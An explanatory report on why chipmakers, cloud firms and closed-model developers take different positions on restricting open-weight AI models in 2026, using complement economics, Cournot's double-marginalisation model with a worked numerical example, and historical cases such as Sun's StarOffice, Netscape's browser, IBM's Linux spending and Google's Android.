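# How a company's place in the AI stack predicts its stance on restricting open-weight models

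## What open weights are and who makes money from them

In July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), led a campaign against government restrictions on AI models that anyone can download. Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign the campaign's open letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic earns its money from Claude, a model that customers can use but cannot download.

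Both positions fit how the two companies make money. A downloadable model still needs chips to run on, so it brings Nvidia business, but it also gives Anthropic's customers an alternative to Claude. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) makes the general point that how a company makes money can help predict where it stands. This is a rough guide, since Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models, yet both signed the letter. Its accuracy depends on what a company gives away when it publishes a model, which restriction a government has in mind, and who else in the industry earns money from the published model.

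### Weights, and what their holder can do

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. A computer can then use the weights to calculate answers to users' questions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a big enough computer can run the model and alter it.

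*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, arranges the ways companies share their models on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Some companies offer a model only through an app, as Midjourney does with its image generator. Others sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the owner's computers. Some API customers may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the weights stay with the owner. All of these are closed models. Their owner can monitor how people use them, turn customers away, raise the price or switch the model off.

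An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Users can run such a model on their own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere. They can fine-tune it for legal drafting or for a language that large companies neglect, and share the altered copy. They can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests.

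People often call these models "open source", but releasing the weights alone doesn't meet the definition published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software. A developer must also release its code and detailed information about its training data (InfoQ, 2024). Without these, outsiders can change a model but cannot rebuild it or check how its maker trained it. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the data requirement. A few research groups do publish everything, including EleutherAI with its Pythia models and the non-profit Ai2 with OLMo.

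Downloadable weights also come with a licence, and some licences reserve a share of the income. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, says that DeepSeek's licence lets anyone use, modify and sell its model, while Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 once they pass a $20 million threshold. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these conditions.

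### Why a release is permanent

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models. Concordia AI, an AI safety company, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so the admission does not come from an opponent of open release.

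Open weights are hard to withdraw because anyone who has saved a copy can post it elsewhere. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but it doesn't remove the copies people already have. The owner of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version and hope that people install it. The publisher also cannot see what people do with their copies, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace it to a user.

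Neither side of the 2026 dispute denies that developers lose control of weights once they release them. The signatories of the July letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concede this point and acknowledge that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is still the wrong response. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the danger of misuse for those models comes mostly from well-resourced groups.

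Because releasing open weights is permanent, regulators have less choice about when to act. After publication, a rule can still apply to companies that host the model and businesses that use it openly, but it cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

### Five kinds of restriction

In this debate, a restriction is any rule that bans, delays, sets conditions on or raises the cost of releasing or using open-weight models. Proposed restrictions fall into five kinds.

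- A ban on release forbids developers to publish the weights of some class of model, for example all models above a certain level of capability.
- A ban on using foreign models leaves the files on the internet but stops domestic companies from building on them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have obliged American companies to get a licence before using those laboratories' models. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. By September, Mozilla's report noted, Washington had debated a ban and declined it.
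- Compulsory testing before release obliges a developer to have a model checked for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A rule of this kind can cover open and closed models alike and still weigh more heavily on the open ones. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter limits for open-weight models, because they cannot add monitoring or block users later. The same test result could then clear a closed model and hold back an open one.
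- Liability or shutdown duties make a developer pay for harm that its model causes, or require it to be able to switch the model off. The owner of a closed model can meet a shutdown duty by turning off its servers. The publisher of weights has no such switch, and Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should answer for harm after a stranger has modified the model.
- Limits on distillation restrict the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. They protect the owners of strong closed models and slow down developers who learn from those models, many of whom publish their weights. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to train Kimi K3.

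A company can oppose one of these and support another, as Anthropic does. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The statement also supports compulsory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation. A ban on Chinese models would remove cheap rivals to Claude, so Anthropic gives up a possible commercial advantage by opposing it, while limits on distillation would protect the company's product.

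The July signatories defend distillation as an ordinary technique but accept targeted legal action against unlawful extraction from closed models. People divide differently over testing. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who favours open-weight models, objected to what he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, because models would have to wait for approval while those from China's developers would not. Saying that somebody is "for" or "against" open weights is therefore not very informative without naming the specific rule.

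### Who sells what

The AI industry can be seen as a stack of layers, each supplying the one above it: chips, cloud computing, models, model hosting, and applications.

Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD sell processors to cloud companies, AI laboratories and governments, either as individual chips or in complete machines. Nvidia, for example, announced a partnership with Meta that covers millions of its processors over several years. A chipmaker's revenue depends on how much computing the world does, and a processor sells for the same price whether it runs Claude or Qwen.

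Cloud companies buy those processors, install them in data centres and rent them out, typically by the hour or under longer contracts. Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest, and CoreWeave specialises in AI. A customer who rents a machine can put any model on it. The big cloud companies also sell ready-made access to models, which spares customers from handling the machine and is priced by the token, a word or piece of a word. Customers pay for both the tokens they send and the tokens the model writes back.

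Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the models. Anthropic has three sources of income, according to the investor site InterCapital. The largest is the API, where software developers and businesses pay per token. Large customers sign fixed-rate contracts for reserved capacity. Individuals subscribe, at $20 a month for the basic plan and $100 to $200 for the larger one.

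A developer that gives its weights away needs another source of revenue. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and also sells access to them on its own cloud, and IBM does the same with its Granite models, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes. Customers who download the weights and run the models themselves do not buy the paid service. Meta can tolerate these lost sales more easily than most developers, since nearly all its revenue comes from advertising on its social networks.

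Hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI use Nvidia's chips to run open-weight models that other companies have published, and charge by the token. A host pays for computing but not for the model itself, unless the licence requires it, so its whole business depends on other companies choosing to publish their models. Hugging Face is mainly a library, with more than three million models to download, while OpenRouter passes requests along to whichever model a customer chooses. According to Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August 2026 for a reported $7.5 billion, and Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion.

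The companies at the top of the stack build finished products. Replit sells a tool that writes software from plain instructions, and Perplexity sells an AI search engine. Their customers mostly pay by subscription, and some applications add charges for heavy use or carry advertising. Models are an expense for these companies, and a wider choice of models helps to keep it down. Replit signed the July letter, and its president, Michele Catasta, spoke to Fortune (2026) against a ban on Chinese models. Application makers do switch models when prices favour it. Vercel, which relays requests from applications to models, found that open-weight models handled 7% of its token traffic in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, though these figures cover only its own customers.

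Few large companies operate in only one layer of the AI stack. Google designs chips, rents out cloud computing, sells the closed Gemini models and publishes the open-weight Gemma models, but its revenue comes largely from advertising. OpenAI sells closed models and published two open-weight ones in August 2025. Nvidia now has the largest library of open models and also sells the chips they run on. A single restriction can raise such a company's income in one division and lower it in another.

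### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a town makes its public swimming pool free. More people swim, so the shop that sells swimsuits does better, while the private pool across the road loses members or cuts its fees to keep them. Economists call swimsuits a complement of the public pool because people use the two together, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. The private pool is a substitute, which people choose instead of the public one, so demand for it falls when the public pool gets cheaper.

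Open-weight models can take revenue from model makers while increasing demand for chips. Suppose a retailer wants a summary of every customer email. If it uses Claude, it pays Anthropic by the token, and Anthropic spends part of that money on computing and keeps the rest. If it uses an open-weight model on a hosting service, it pays the host, which also spends part of the money on computing. The chipmaker earns money either way, but Anthropic earns money only if the retailer uses Claude. The open-weight model is also usually cheaper, so retailers that would not have paid the higher price start summarising their emails too, which takes more chips. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), when weights are free, the value that model makers cannot keep passes to the hardware layer.

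Open weights add less to demand for chips when the model is small, because people can run it on a computer they already own instead of buying a new chip. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied llama.cpp, a free program that stores weights in a compressed form so that a model with seven billion weights fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Even in this project, contributors made far more changes to support Nvidia's chips than any other company's, roughly 800 compared with about 420 for Apple's.

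The better a free model is, the more closely it can substitute for a paid one. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the research group Epoch AI's combined measure of ability. On another index, Mozilla put the best open model in September three points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price. Yet according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), many customers still pay several times the open price for a closed model, partly because switching is costly and partly because some want a supplier they can hold to account. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, use of both open and closed models grew, and demand for computing did not fall. One would expect this if free models complement chips and are imperfect substitutes for paid models, but the whole market was expanding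 at the time, so the growth cannot be credited to R1 alone.

Pressure on closed developers first affects the prices they can charge. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst pointed out that Nvidia can afford to offer its own strong models at low cost because it mainly wants to sell chips, which could push down the price Anthropic charges for Claude.

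## Why a firm gains when the products used with its own become cheap

By 2002 several large firms were paying programmers to write open-source software, which anyone could use and change without charge. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft manager who ran a small software company, explained why in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog, Joel on Software. A company gains when the complements of its product, meaning the products used with it, cost as little as possible. The lowest price that can last is the commodity price, which buyers pay when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods. Spolsky argued that smart companies commoditise their complements, which means pushing them towards that price.

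Microsoft gained in this way when personal computers became cheap. It licensed IBM an operating system for its PC but kept the right to license the same system to other manufacturers. Hundreds of them built copies of the IBM machine, and competition among them drove down prices and profit margins. More people bought computers, and every computer needed an operating system, which Microsoft sold. Spolsky gave a similar explanation for why IBM, Sun and Netscape supported free software, although he conceded that Netscape's programmers may have hit on the strategy by accident, so a decision that fits a company's commercial interest was not necessarily made for that reason.

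Spolsky counts the time it takes to set up a program, retrain staff and convert existing work as part of its price. He liked the free Mozilla browser but did not switch to it because he was too used to one keyboard shortcut. He concluded that software companies can easily make hardware interchangeable, but hardware companies have great difficulty doing the same to software. Vercel's customers moved quickly to open-weight models in 2026, which suggests that AI models are easier to swap than office programs. Chipmakers may therefore have a better chance of commoditising models than Spolsky's rule implies.

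### Holding one layer and opening the others

Gwern Branwen's essay *Laws of Tech* turned Spolsky's observation into a general account of how companies in a stack divide the money. A smartphone is not much use if it lacks a radio, an operating system or applications, so nothing about the phone itself settles how much of its price each supplier should get. In the strategy Branwen describes, a company dominates one layer and encourages so much competition in the neighbouring layers that nobody there can charge much more than cost. This is cheaper than trying to own every layer, where nimbler rivals may beat it in each one. The finished product gets cheaper, more people buy it, and the company with the one scarce layer collects most of the gain. No supplier in a crowded layer can grow strong enough to dictate terms to it.

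Branwen applies this to AI. Companies that earn their money from advertising or hardware, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, have released many trained models and datasets, while companies that sell the use of models, such as OpenAI, tend to release less. The cloud company CoreWeave was an early funder of EleutherAI's attempt to reproduce GPT-3, a model OpenAI had kept closed. Kleppmann (2008), in *The economic case for open source (for Google, Nokia etc.)*, had already given a similar explanation for Google's free Android system, which is that cheap phone software brings more people to the mobile web pages where Google sells advertising.

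Both writers picked cases that fit, so their examples show that companies use the strategy but not how often. Branwen also points out a drawback. Suppliers with almost no profit cannot pay for research, so Apple has apparently had to lend money to its parts makers. Training AI models is expensive, so a chipmaker that wants free models may end up paying for some of them itself.

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, gave a similar explanation based on case studies of four projects, including Linux. A firm cannot charge for its improvements to open code, because anyone can copy them, but it can earn more from a complement, a product of its own that people use with the code. By this reasoning, a company should release its own code only if the extra profit on the complement exceeds the profit it gives up on the code. A small or lagging firm can meet that condition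 most easily, since it has little profit to give up.

Lerner and Tirole also saw a limit to how much firms will contribute. When Linux improves, every firm that sells chips, databases or support for it benefits, including firms that contributed nothing. Each firm is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others, and they will all spend too little unless they form a consortium to share the cost.

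### Two monopolists with the same customers

A company gains most from a free complement if a single seller would otherwise have controlled it. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot explained why in 1838, in a chapter reprinted in English as Cournot (2008). He imagined that one company owned all the copper and another all the zinc, that people used the two metals only to make brass, and that neither cost anything to produce. When the copper owner raises its price, brass becomes more expensive, people buy less of it, and the zinc owner loses sales. Each owner ignores the sales that the other loses when it raises its own price, so both prices end up higher than would be most profitable for the two companies combined.

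D(p) is the quantity of brass that people buy at price p, and D′(p), which is negative, is the rate at which that quantity changes as the price rises. Each kilogram of brass contains copper worth p₁ and zinc worth p₂, and p is their sum. The copper owner earns p₁D(p), which is greatest when D(p) + p₁D′(p) = 0. The zinc owner's earnings are greatest when D(p) + p₂D′(p) = 0. Adding the two conditions gives 2D(p) + pD′(p) = 0. A single owner of both metals would maximize pD(p), which requires D(p) + pD′(p) = 0, and Cournot proved that this always gives a lower price for brass. Consumers therefore gain along with the owners when two such monopolists merge, unlike when competitors merge.

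Economists call the problem double marginalisation, because each seller adds its own margin to the final price. The American engineer Charles Ellet reached Cournot's result independently in 1839 (Linnemer 2022, *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*). Ellet calculated that the toll on a transport route would rise by a third if two companies divided the route. The overcharge grows with the number of monopolists a buyer has to pay.

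### A worked example

A hypothetical market for AI computing gives the same result in numbers. Buyers need one unit of chips for each unit of a model. The number of pairs they buy is 100 minus the price of a pair, and neither product costs anything to make.

At first one company sells all the chips and another sells the only model, which is closed. If the chip seller expects the model to cost 33.3, the number of units it can sell is 66.7 minus its own price, and it earns most by charging half of 66.7, or 33.3. The model seller also charges 33.3, for the same reason. Buyers pay 66.7 for the pair and take 33.3 units, so each company earns 33.3 × 33.3, or 1,111. A single owner of both products would have charged 50 and earned 2,500, more than the two companies combined. Separate ownership therefore raises the price from 50 to 66.7, which is Ellet's extra third.

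If other developers publish open-weight models of equal quality that buyers can use for free, the chip seller could keep the total bill at 66.7 by charging all of it for chips. It would sell the same 33.3 units as before and double its profit to 2,222. It would earn even more, 2,500, by charging 50 and selling 50 units. Lerner and Tirole use this kind of reasoning when they say that Intel's profits would increase if free Linux replaced Windows. The closed-model seller would earn nothing, since its customers could get an equally good model for free.

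A government then requires anyone who runs an open-weight model to take on extra work, such as monitoring its users, which adds 20 to the cost of each unit. The closed seller can now charge 20, or slightly less, without losing its customers. The chip seller cuts its price to 40 and earns 1,600, while the closed seller earns 800. A ban on open-weight models would restore the first situation.

| Situation | Chip price | Model price | Units sold | Chip seller earns | Closed-model seller earns |
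|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model only, or a ban on open models | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Free open models | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Open models cost 20 more per unit | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

A duty that added more than 33.3 per unit would have the same effect as a ban, because the closed seller would not want to charge more than 33.3 anyway.

Other restrictions can lower the quality of open models instead of raising the cost of using them. If limits on distillation or a compulsory delay made open models worth 20 less to buyers, the closed seller could again charge 20, and both companies would earn the same as under the duty. Compulsory testing is different because the developer pays for it once per model, however much people use the model. A cheap test may therefore leave the price of use unchanged, but one so expensive or strict that developers stop publishing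 weights has the effect of a ban.

### The stake and what it predicts

A firm's stake in a restriction is how much the restriction would change its profit. If the market starts with free open models, the duty would change the chip seller's profit by −900 and the closed seller's by +800, and a ban would change them by −1,389 and +1,111. A firm should oppose a rule that lowers its profit and support one that raises it, so the chip seller should oppose both rules and the closed seller should support both. Firms with larger stakes should lobby harder, since it is worth spending more to prevent a loss of 1,389 than a loss of 10. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, name lobbying as one way established model developers might keep new competitors out.

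Buyers, including application makers such as Replit, also lose from restrictions. The total difference between the most they would have paid for their units and what they do pay is 1,250 when open models are free, 800 under the duty and 556 under a ban.

When several companies have market power, each gains less from free models. Suppose a cloud monopolist stands between the chip seller and the buyer. With a closed model, the three companies each charge 25 and earn 625. With free models, the chip seller and the cloud company each charge 33.3 and earn 1,111. Each gains 486, compared with the 1,389 that the chip seller gained on its own. Each can also hope that the other will do the lobbying, a problem Lerner and Tirole described for open-source projects. A joint letter is one easy way to reduce this problem.

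In the example so far, open and closed models are equally good. If every buyer values the closed model at 10 more than an open one, its seller can charge 10 even when open models are free, and earns 500. A ban raises this to 1,344, so the seller gains 844 from it, compared with 1,111 when the models are equally good. If the advantage is worth 50 or more, free models no longer limit the closed seller's price, so it gains nothing from a ban. Closed developers therefore have most to gain from restrictions when open models have almost caught up, as they have in 2026 by the measures of Epoch AI and Mozilla.

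How the sellers set prices matters less, because in each version the chip seller loses from a ban and the closed seller gains, though the amounts differ. Cournot assumed that they choose prices at the same time. If the chip seller goes first, it charges 50, the model seller responds with 25, and under a ban they earn 1,250 and 625. Sellers who negotiate can avoid the double margin. *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* models monopolists who bargain with their customers and sell as much as a single monopolist would. *Pricing of Complements in the U.S. Freight Railroads* provides some evidence that this happens in practice. It used nationally representative price data on coal shipments and did not find higher prices where two railways owned the route than where one did. If the two sellers in the example agreed on a total price of 50 under a ban and split the proceeds evenly, each would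 earn 1,250.

A firm's interest in keeping complementary products cheap can reverse when its own position changes, and Branwen gives an example from outside software. In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, which owns the game Dungeons & Dragons, let other publishers use its core rules under an open licence, expecting their books to help sell its own expensive rulebook. The game became very popular. In November 2022 the company tried to replace the licence with a more restrictive one, but it backed down after other publishers threatened to abandon its rules and defend the old licence in court.

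### Where the prediction fails

The strategy works only for a company that has something scarce to sell. If dozens of firms made identical chips and sold them at cost, none would earn anything whether models were free or not, so they would have no stake in a ban. The closed-model seller would then have the only margin in the market and would earn 2,500 under a ban, making its stake more than twice as large as before. Spolsky accused Sun of overlooking this when it promoted both free software and programs that ran on any maker's hardware, leaving itself nothing scarce to sell.

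Branwen gives Stability AI as a similar case. The company paid for the development of the Stable Diffusion image models and published their weights. Hobbyists, cloud companies and specialised competitors benefited, but few customers wanted Stability's own hosting service. Stability had commoditised its main product without having a profitable product to sell alongside it.

Firms that compete with one another can still have a stake in the price of products used with their own. Cournot also considered copper and zinc producers who compete among themselves, in a market where each extra tonne costs more to produce than the last. A tax on copper then lowers the price of zinc, because people buy less brass. Competing chipmakers that have already built their capacity could lose from a restriction on models in the same way.

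If a company that sells both chips and closed models has a monopoly in chips, none of these restrictions changes its profit. When open models are free, it can charge 50 for its chips, give its own model away and earn 2,500. Under a ban, it can sell the chips and model together for 50 and again earn 2,500. The duty makes no difference either, since buyers can use the company's own model instead.

This is a version of the one-monopoly-profit theory. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) illustrates it with a games console. Players value the console at $100 if many studios compete to make games for it, and at $70 if the console maker monopolises the games. The maker could earn $20 per player by taking over the games, but it would have to cut the console's price by $30 to keep its customers. In the same way, a chip monopolist with its own closed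 model would lose from a ban on open models if they could do useful things that its own could not.

Farrell and Katz (1999), in *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*, model a firm that monopolises one component and also makes its own version of the other. The firm does best to sell that version at cost, to make independent suppliers charge less. Morningstar's analyst saw Nvidia's models as this kind of threat to Claude's prices. The tactic can backfire, because independent suppliers who expect it have less reason to improve their products.

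The result depends on a real monopoly in chips. A company that competes with other chipmakers and also sells a closed model makes most of its profit on the model, so it has much the same stake as a closed developer. Even with a monopoly, Farrell and Weiser list eight ways the argument can fail. One is that a complement may grow into a rival, as Microsoft feared when Netscape's browser began to offer programmers an alternative to Windows. Branwen sees the same danger for Google, since AI models can improve search but Google loses advertising if people start asking the models instead of searching. Another exception is that a firm may want to charge some customers more than others. Controlling the model might let a chip seller find out which customers value computing most, and open models would remove that advantage.

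Free models let the chip seller in the example sell more units and charge more for each. If cheap models do not raise total use, it gains only from the higher price. A hospital that needs 40 units a year to process its records may not need more because models get cheaper. The chip seller can still gain by raising its price by what the hospital saves, unless a rival chipmaker or a long fixed-price contract prevents it. Use may also stay flat because, as Spolsky argued, the cost of setting up a free model can cancel the saving.

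A company may also own shares in the firms that cheap models hurt. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Nvidia in the model developers Cohere and Inflection AI. If the chip seller in the example owned half of the closed developer and did not change its prices, its loss from a ban would fall from 1,389 to 833, so it would still oppose the ban, but less strongly.

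A small stake in a closed developer can reverse the prediction for a company that earns little on each unit. Suppose a cloud company adds a margin of 5 to every unit of computing. A ban on open models reduces its sales from 47.5 units to 31.7, so it loses 79. If it owned a tenth of the closed developer, its share of that developer's profit would rise by 100, and it would gain 21 from the ban overall. A regulator who knew only that the company sold cloud computing would wrongly expect it to oppose the ban.

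## Office suites, browsers and operating systems that firms gave away

Software companies gave away office suites, browsers and operating systems long before anyone published a large AI model, so we can follow their profits in the years since. A long antitrust case against Microsoft also made some of their private reasoning public. Four well-known cases fit the pattern that Spolsky described.

| Company | Gave away | Earned its money from | Main rival |
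|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape, 1998 | Web browser | Server software, its website | Microsoft (Internet Explorer) |
| Sun, 1999–2000 | Office suite | Servers and storage | Microsoft (Office) |
| IBM, from 2001 | Programmers' work on Linux | Servers, consulting, business software | Sun (Solaris) and Microsoft (Windows) |
| Google, 2008 | Android and Chrome | Advertising | Apple, Microsoft, Nokia |

### Sun and the free office suite

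Sun Microsystems made many of the servers that ran company networks and websites. In August 1999 it bought Star Division, a German company whose StarOffice suite had about four million users. Star had charged businesses for the suite. Sun made it free for everyone and charged only for support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Acquires Linux Software Maker* (1999). In July 2000 Sun announced that it would also publish the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, through a new project called OpenOffice.org.

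Sun wanted businesses to replace desktop computers with simple terminals that ran programs on a Sun server. Businesses objected that the terminals could not run enough applications, and an analyst told the Los Angeles Times that Sun bought StarOffice to answer that objection. According to Fellows, Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, told reporters that he had found a way to use office software to sell more servers. In an interview excerpted by Webster (1999) in *ComputerWorld*, Sun said the deal was good for the company because it "makes its money selling servers and storage".

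Sun gave other audiences different reasons. McNealy suggested that the government could use StarOffice "to lower our taxes a little", according to GCN's *Sun Microsystems offers free release of StarOffice open-source, thin-client suite* (1999). In its announcement to programmers, Sun Microsystems (2000) cited innovation, open file formats and an alternative to other suites, and did not link the release to server sales. None of these arguments was false, since a free suite could save public money while also earning Sun a profit.

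The plan barely affected Microsoft. Its Office suite still had 95% of the market in 2007, according to W. P. Carey's *To pay or not to pay* (2007). Microsoft's *Financial Review* reports that the division that sold Office earned $11.9 billion in operating profit on $18.9 billion of revenue in the year to June 2009. Sun lost $2.23 billion in the same twelve months. It had lost $5.6 billion since 2002, with only two profitable years, according to Robertson's *Sun absorbs $147M loss as Oracle deal looms* (2009). Oracle, a business software company, agreed in April 2009 to buy Sun for $7.4 billion.

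The difficulty of switching protected Office, since a company that left it risked trouble with every document it exchanged. When Sun published the code, the publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that Microsoft's control of Office file formats mattered at least as much to its monopoly as its control of the operating system. Computerworld's *Forrester* reported that 80% of 152 technology managers surveyed by Forrester Research still used Office and 8% used an alternative, and the analyst in charge named compatibility with Office as a key obstacle. Forrester's later *Office Productivity Software Is No Closer To Becoming A Commodity* found that support for open-source suites had fallen from 13% of firms in 2011 to 5% in 2013, though Forrester warned that its sample did not fully represent the market.

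StarOffice ran on Windows, Linux and IBM's OS/2 as well as on Sun's own Solaris, so a company could adopt it without buying anything from Sun. Sun's losses came mainly from falling server sales. The free suite did not cause the losses, but it gave customers little reason to buy Sun's servers.

### Netscape's browser

Netscape, which popularised web browsing, sold its Navigator browser to businesses along with software for running websites. Microsoft included its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows at no extra charge and, as *Laws of Tech* notes, let businesses use it free too. The share of Netscape's revenue that came from Navigator and its successor fell from about 45% at the end of 1996 to 13% a year later.

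On 22 January 1998 Netscape made its browser free and promised to publish the code of its next version. The press release, reprinted in Baker (2008), *Anyone remember this?*, gave a public reason, that thousands of outside programmers would improve the browser, and a commercial one, that a free browser would prepare the market for Netscape's business software and website. Netscape had little browser revenue left to lose. From its reported figures, browser sales came to roughly $27 million of about $150 million in revenue in the third quarter of 1997, and they were falling fast.

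Netscape's revenue recovered to $162 million in the quarter to October 1998, 8% more than a year before, and the company made a profit of $2.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AOL, Netscape to Create Web Commerce Giant*. But the trial judge in the antitrust case found that Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 70% in early 1996 to around 50% by late summer 1998, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to around 50% (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). These findings cover only the first months after the release, but Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market by 2002.

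The judge did not think price or quality explained most of the change. By late 1996 an average user saw little difference between the browsers, and in 1998 an internal Microsoft review described Internet Explorer as "seen as a commodity". Microsoft had also restricted how computer makers could feature Navigator and had made deals with internet providers to promote its own browser. Publishing the code did not remove these obstacles. Netscape's other products also faced free competition. Microsoft included a web server with its server version of Windows, and programmers were already sharing a free one called Apache.

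Microsoft gave away Internet Explorer to protect a far larger business, Windows. A government filing on the U.S. Department of Justice website quotes Bill Gates warning that Netscape was trying to commoditise the operating system by moving key programming interfaces into the browser. If programs ran in any browser, customers would care less about having Windows. Microsoft earned nothing directly from Internet Explorer, but in the last quarter of 2002 Windows for personal computers made $1.97 billion in operating profit on $2.44 billion of sales. The strategy succeeded, although antitrust courts found that some of Microsoft's methods broke the law.

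AOL, then the largest online service, agreed in November 1998 to buy Netscape with $4.2 billion of its own shares. According to The Baltimore Sun's *AOL completes $10 billion acquisition of Netscape* (1999), the deal was worth $10 billion when it closed in March 1999 because AOL's share price had climbed. Netscape's shareholders benefited from that rise. AOL executives testified that they had mainly wanted Netscape's website, online-commerce business, name and staff, and AOL promised to keep Internet Explorer as the default browser for its new users.

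Netscape failed as a business, and AOL stopped developing its browser in 2003. A new non-profit, the Mozilla Foundation, took over the published code and released Firefox the following year. The programmer Eric Raymond, whose account *Laws of Tech* reprints, had judged the release of Netscape's code a success because it stopped Microsoft from gaining control of the web's technical standards.

### IBM and Google had something else to sell

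In December 2000 IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, announced that the company would spend $1 billion on Linux, the free operating system, over the following year. IBM had its own operating systems, but it earned far more from machines, databases and consulting. Spolsky thought IBM backed Linux to help its consulting business, since customers who spend less on software have more left to spend on advice about using it. In January 2002 IBM reported that it had recovered most of the money, but this was its own accounting, and Linux sales are hard to separate from what IBM would have sold anyway.

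As early as the 1980s, the computer maker DEC paid for a free window system for Unix machines, to stop the one Sun was promoting from becoming a standard that Sun controlled. Raymond wrote that this moved competition towards hardware, where DEC was strong.

Linux hurt Sun more than it hurt Microsoft. A business that put Linux on a cheap machine with an Intel processor no longer needed Sun's expensive hardware or its Solaris system. The research firm Meta Group estimated that Linux made up 15% to 20% of new server operating systems in early 2003 (Galli, 2003, *Microsoft Warns SEC of Open-Source Threat*). Microsoft's server business still grew, earning $498 million in the last quarter of 2002 and $5 billion in the year to June 2009, although the later figure covers a wider range of products. IBM bought Red Hat, the largest seller of support for Linux, for $34 billion in 2019.

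Google bought Android in 2005 and began offering its operating system free to phone makers in 2008, the year it also released the Chrome browser. It published most of the code for both. In public it emphasised openness and faster innovation, but both products also led people to Google's search engine and advertisements. Android now runs on about seven in ten smartphones, and Chrome handles roughly two thirds of web browsing. Evidence in a US antitrust case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple devices, which gives some idea of what control over access to search is worth.

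Microsoft, which had charged manufacturers for its phone software, wrote off $7.6 billion in 2015, mostly on the phone business it had bought from Nokia. Google kept control of some products that manufacturers needed, including its app store. It required manufacturers that wanted the store to install its search app and browser, and the European Commission fined it €4.34 billion in 2018 for this and related practices. A court later cut the fine to €4.1 billion.

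IBM and Google, unlike Sun, profited because customers who took the free product still had a reason to buy something from them or saw their advertisements.

### Microsoft's case against open source

Microsoft had the most to lose from free software, and its executives attacked it in public. In 2001 Jim Allchin, who ran the Windows business, called open source a destroyer of intellectual property and said he worried about governments encouraging it. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, called Linux "a cancer" in a newspaper interview. They objected especially to Linux's licence, the GNU General Public License, which obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to publish their changes. Ballmer wrongly suggested that companies using any open-source software would have to open the rest of their own. A company can run its private programs on Linux without publishing them.

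Microsoft described the threat differently to its investors. In a filing in early 2003, it warned that if open source gained acceptance, its sales might fall and it might have to cut its prices. The filing also mentioned campaigns to make governments require open-source software. It isn't clear from either document whether the executives believed their public arguments, but the filing shows that Microsoft had a financial stake.

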